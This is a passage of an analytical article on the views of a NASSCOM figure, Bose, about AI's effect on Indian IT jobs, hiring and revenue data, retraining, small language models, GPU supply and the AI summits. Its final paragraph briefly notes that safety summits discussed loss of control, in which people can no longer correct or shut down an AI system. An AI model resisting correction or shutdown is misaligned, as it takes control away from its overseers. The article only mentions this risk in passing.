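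The numbers come from Bose, who did not say how many companies the executives came from or what they did afterwards. He said awareness was growing in healthcare, manufacturing and agriculture, but companies still had to find uses that suited their own industry before they could adopt AI deeply. NASSCOM's chair, Srikanth Velamakanni, said in September 2026 that Indian companies would have five to ten years of work putting AI into use even if innovation stopped that day, according to Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026).

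## Public views on jobs, investment and India's AI strategy

Bose is optimistic about jobs because, like Velamakanni, he expects companies to need years of help putting AI into use. He expressed closely matching views in his February 2026 remarks to PTI and in a longer Financial Chronicle interview that Deccan Chronicle published. Searches found no earlier or later interview, so it is unclear whether his views have changed.

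### The argument about jobs

Bose told PTI that developers are building AI all over the world, but that deploying it takes people. He expected India's technology companies to grow because the country has a large supply of them. There might be "some turbulence", Rediff reported, but only in the short run, provided that workers kept their skills up to date. He said NASSCOM and its partners would train 150,000 people in AI-based development "in the next few months", and that NASSCOM was working with the government on college courses.

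In the interview, he called the change "job transformation rather than job displacement". He applied this to software services and to outsourced office work such as call centres, payroll and financial research. He said AI takes over the repetitive tasks within a job and the worker moves on to the rest.

A foreign insurer that buys an AI system to assess claims, for example, still needs someone to connect it to old databases, clean up the records, test its decisions and watch for errors. NASSCOM listed much the same work in June 2026, when it argued that AI would strengthen India's technology services. It estimated that the sector already earned $10–12 billion from AI services, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Tech Services Sector Set To Benefit From AI Revolution*. That is 3–4% of the industry's $315 billion total revenue.

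The argument holds only if deploying AI continues to need a lot of labour. If AI agents can also connect the databases and run the tests, companies could buy far more AI without hiring many more people to install it. The argument also requires that new work arrives as fast as old work disappears, and that the same workers can do the new work.

### Hiring and revenue in 2026

Recent hiring supports Bose less than it first appears to. India's five largest technology services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The 2025 figure was unusually low because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the five, was laying off nearly 20,000 people.

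Revenue grew slowly. The table shows each company's hiring and its revenue growth from the previous quarter. The growth figures come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

| Company | Revenue growth, July–September 2026 | Change in staff |
|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | 2.3% | +6,450 |
| Infosys | 1.2% | +4,480 |
| TCS | 0.5% | +4,258 |
| Wipro | Flat | Large fall |

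Gaurav Vasu, head of the research firm UnearthInsight, expected the top five to increase staff by 3–4% over the full year, roughly in line with revenue growth of 2–4%. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, revenue should be growing much faster than headcount, and so far it is not. This is the best evidence for Bose's claim that there is no collapse, though it is weaker evidence that the work has changed. Ramkumar Ramamoorthy of the advisory firm Catalincs saw no material change in how these companies operate or staff their work, and warned that hiring always rises in these months because graduates start then, according to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026).

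The totals also don't show which workers are gaining and losing. HCLTech hired 7,192 new graduates between April and September, but its total staff rose by only 3,158, based on figures in Prokerala's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). The rest of its workforce therefore shrank by about 4,000. Similarly, Infosys hired 8,000 graduates but had a net gain of only about 4,500 staff. Some of those who left will have resigned for better jobs, so these differences are not counts of layoffs.

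Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, said the people most at risk had five to 12 years' experience in application maintenance, manual testing and basic technical support. Layoffs in that group exceeded replacement hiring. Hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16% a year, but Sharma said people losing traditional jobs might lack the skills for the new ones. A company can therefore keep the same number of jobs while an experienced tester loses one and a graduate gains another. Bose's word "transformation" describes the change at that company well but leaves out the tester's job loss.

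Pricing creates a further problem. If AI lets 70 programmers do the work of 100, the client will want to pay for only 70, and the outsourcing company must find new work for the other 30 or let them go. Analysts at the bank BNP Paribas studied 15 Indian companies and found that clients were demanding such savings, which was shrinking the companies' older business, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). The analysts expected revenue excluding acquisitions to do worse in the year to March 2027 than in the year before, and companies now expected a recovery only in the following financial year. Shares in the 15 companies had fallen by about 23% in 2026 before the results, then rose by a median of 5%.

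AI work is filling part of the gap. TCS's AI revenue reached an annual rate of $3.1 billion, more than a tenth of its total, and HCLTech's revenue from what it calls advanced AI rose 78% in a year to $219 million. But companies define AI revenue differently, and some of it probably replaces older work for the same clients. Total revenue is a better test of Bose's prediction that companies will grow, and it is rising only slightly.

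### Can India retrain its workforce?

Indian companies can train employees on a huge scale. Deloitte and NASSCOM reported that TCS trained 350,000 employees in AI during 2023–24 and Wipro trained 220,000. Yet TCS made its record layoffs soon afterwards. There is no record of how many of the dismissed employees had taken the courses, but training most of the workforce did not prevent the cuts.

Bose's 150,000 trainees would be about 2.5% of the nearly six million people who, by his estimate, work in software development in India. He did not say what they would be able to do after the training. NASSCOM's research suggests that familiarity with AI tools is no longer the main shortage among younger staff. According to IANS's *India Set to Lead Global AI-Native Talent Hub* (2026), NASSCOM rated nearly 70% of early-career technology workers as proficient in AI but called for stronger engineering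 fundamentals so that they do not come to rely on it. The training task is much larger outside the technology industry. The World Economic Forum's *The future of jobs in India* (2025) estimated that more than 70 million Indian workers may not get the training they need within five years.

Bose's views are among the more optimistic that NASSCOM has published. Its head of research, Ketaki Karnik, also stressed training when NASSCOM and the jobs website Indeed published a joint study, and CIO&Leader's *Human + AI Will Define the Future of Work by 2027* reported a similar view, that the content of jobs is changing rather than their number. But MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian IT Recasts Talent Strategy as AI Reshapes Operations* reported that in 2025, days after TCS announced its first 12,000 job cuts, NASSCOM warned of a period of "rightsizing". That October, NASSCOM helped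 the government think tank NITI Aayog produce *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025). In the foreword, the think tank's chief executive, BVR Subrahmanyam, wrote that by 2031 the technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs or create up to four million opportunities, depending on "the choices we make today".

### The November 2026 budget request

NASSCOM asked MeitY and the finance ministry to design an AI transformation scheme to support companies that develop AI products and services in India, including ones that clients pay for by subscription, use or result. This would help companies move away from charging for programmers' time, the pricing model most threatened by savings from AI. Workers would retrain on supervised client projects as well as in courses, according to Business Standard's *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme, ESOP tax relief in Budget 2027* (2026).

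NASSCOM said smaller companies would struggle most, because they find it harder to pay for development, hire specialists and release staff from current projects for training. It proposed that they share technical facilities and work together on projects. It also wanted to change a tax break for companies that take on extra staff, raising the salary limit from ₹25,000 to ₹100,000 a month so that entry-level technology jobs would qualify.

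Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth* reports that NASSCOM wanted public help with the cost of new products and retraining, arguing that companies must pay for these before they earn anything from them. The request fits Bose's view that the industry is in transition, but it is harder to reconcile with his statement in February that Indian companies had no major worry. In April, NASSCOM's chair had already made restoring revenue growth a priority, according to Rediff's *Nasscom To Focus On AI Integration And Revenue Growth* (2026).

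NASSCOM has a stake in both messages. Its members benefit when clients, investors and graduates believe that Indian technology companies will prosper from AI, as Bose told reporters at an international summit they would. Members also benefit from subsidies, so NASSCOM has a reason to emphasise their difficulties in a budget request. No source connects Bose with drafting the request.

### Small models instead of frontier models

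Bose wants smaller AI models trained on Indian languages and culture, for use in farming, education and healthcare. He does not want India to compete with the United States or China to build the most capable models. "The opportunity for India is not in replicating frontier models built elsewhere," he told Financial Chronicle.

Part of his reasoning is cost. A model with fewer parameters, the numbers it learns in training, needs less computing power for each answer, which matters for a service that might reach hundreds of millions of people who can pay little or nothing. A farmer who describes a crop disease aloud in Marathi needs a system that can interpret the speech and has information about local crops. The system doesn't need to be able to prove theorems. Developers of frontier models also have less reason to collect data in languages whose speakers bring in little revenue.

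The government's programme is more ambitious than Bose described. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, funds computing power, models, skills and work on safe AI. By August 2026 it had chosen 20 proposals for foundation models. Eight were for small language models and 12 were for large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text, images and speech, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). One model from the programme, built by the startup Sarvam AI, has 105 billion parameters. It is much smaller than the trillion-parameter models Bose was comparing India with, but far too big to run on a phone.

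Some of these models do well on the tasks Bose cares about. Several beat leading frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially at understanding documents, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. The lead may not last if frontier developers put more effort into Indian languages.

The approach also leaves India dependent on foreign suppliers for the most capable systems, which its outsourcing companies need for much of their work for clients abroad. A supplier could raise prices or withdraw access. Bose seems aware of this. He said India must build "self-sustaining AI capacity over time" and that it was not building frontier models "at this stage", and he listed advanced AI among its long-term goals.

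Bose saw the government's role as that of an "ecosystem enabler", with policies that adapt as the technology changes. He credited the Mission's allocation of about ₹100 billion with starting work on models and expanding computing power. Most of that money had not been paid out when he spoke. The agency that runs the Mission had received ₹4 billion by 9 February 2026, or 3.9% of the total, according to the website veda.ng, which cites a parliamentary reply. Work could still go ahead despite the low spending, because private suppliers buy the chips and the government subsidises their use.

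### Data, computing power and skills

Bose named three obstacles to AI in India. One is a shortage of good data in the country's many languages, particularly annotated data, which is labelled by people so that a model can learn from it. A recording of spoken Tamil, for instance, is much more useful for training with an accurate transcript. Bose said government and universities were building such datasets from scratch. The government's data-sharing platform, AIKosh, held 7,541 datasets in February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau, but the total does not show how many cover Indian languages or how good they are.

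He also wanted more computing power. India had around 30,000 GPUs, he said, while some single companies abroad had more than 300,000. His figure was probably out of date or limited to chips already running. Suppliers had committed 38,231 GPUs to the IndiaAI Mission as of 25 March 2026, the latest exact count found, according to IANS (2026), and the government had been giving a figure above 38,000 since February. Installation can lag well behind these commitments. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reported that in June 2025 suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs then approved. The count also excludes GPUs in India outside the scheme. Bose's comparison still holds, because 38,231 is only about an eighth of 300,000.

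It is less clear that a shortage of chips is holding India back. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that the government planned to let suppliers sell spare capacity abroad, and quoted a senior official as saying, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." By August the government had approved about 9.3 million hours of subsidised GPU time for 237 projects. The Mission's 38,231 GPUs could supply that in about ten days, though the 9.3 million hours may not include separate allocations for training foundation models.

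Startups with little funding may still be unable to afford the computing power to train a model. Each subsidised GPU costs them about ₹65 an hour, and training can take hundreds of GPUs for weeks. Other startups may have the chips but lack the data or customers to use them. In either case, the 10,000 GPUs the government is now adding will help less than Bose's comparison with foreign companies suggests.

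The remaining obstacle is skills, especially among people without a technical education. A loan officer or nurse who uses an AI system needs to recognise when its answer is wrong. For specialists, Bose cited a 2024 study that estimated demand at about 600,000 AI engineers and supply at 450,000, and he estimated that supply had since grown by 50–70%. That growth would bring supply to between 675,000 and 765,000, more than the 2024 demand. If a shortage remains, either demand has also grown quickly or his estimate is too high.

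### Why Bose expects no dot-com crash

Financial Chronicle asked Bose whether the trillions of dollars going into AI could end like the dot-com boom, when internet shares soared in the late 1990s and collapsed from 2000. He did not expect a repeat. He said that AI requires heavy spending on chips and data centres at the start and that returns come over several years as more companies adopt it, so investors should expect low profits today and not see them as a sign of failure.

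However, slow returns on heavy early spending can cause a crash even when predictions about the technology are right. In the 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic. The traffic eventually came, but many of them went bankrupt because their debts fell due first.

The same could happen to a company that borrows $1 billion for a data centre and must repay it within five years. If customers arrive in the sixth year, the company may have to sell the building at a loss, and lenders who see this will be slower to fund the next data centre. Waiting for customers is also more expensive with GPUs than it was with cable, because newer chips soon outperform older ones.

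Bose's argument is stronger for companies that can fund data centres with profits from other businesses, because no lender can force them to sell. Whether a crash follows depends on how much of the spending is funded by debt and how long investors will wait, and he did not discuss either.

Demand under India's GPU scheme has grown more slowly than supply, as Bose's account would predict, but suppliers cannot simply wait for it. In the latest bidding round, the government has agreed to buy five years of GPU time from the winners and pass it on to users as they apply. This moves much of the risk of a slow start from suppliers to taxpayers.

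Bose also accepted that data centres are "power hungry". He said the main question was where the electricity came from, and pointed to India's growing solar capacity and to more efficient cooling.

### Safety and the AI summits

Bose discusses safety mainly as something companies need in order to deploy AI widely. He told Financial Chronicle that emphasis on a "trust layer" was growing, and that trust, safety and reliability become critical when companies use AI at scale. He did not explain what the layer would contain. For the insurer, it might include tests for biased decisions, a record of each decision and a person to review disputed claims.

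He described the international AI summits as progressing from risks and harm at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 to action in France and then impact in India. He said the conversation had "matured", which suggests he approved of the change. His summary leaves out the 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies made commitments on the safety of frontier models. He stressed the range of startups and research on show at India's summit and a declaration on "human-centric AI", which he said more than 80 countries and international organisations had signed.

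The change of emphasis suits NASSCOM's members, who earn money from deploying AI and would bear some of the cost of stricter safety rules. It may also reflect the priorities of a country where many people still lack good schools and doctors. But wider deployment does not remove the risks discussed at Bletchley, and it gives a faulty or misused system more ways to do harm. Those risks included catastrophic misuse and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. No statement by Bose on either was found.
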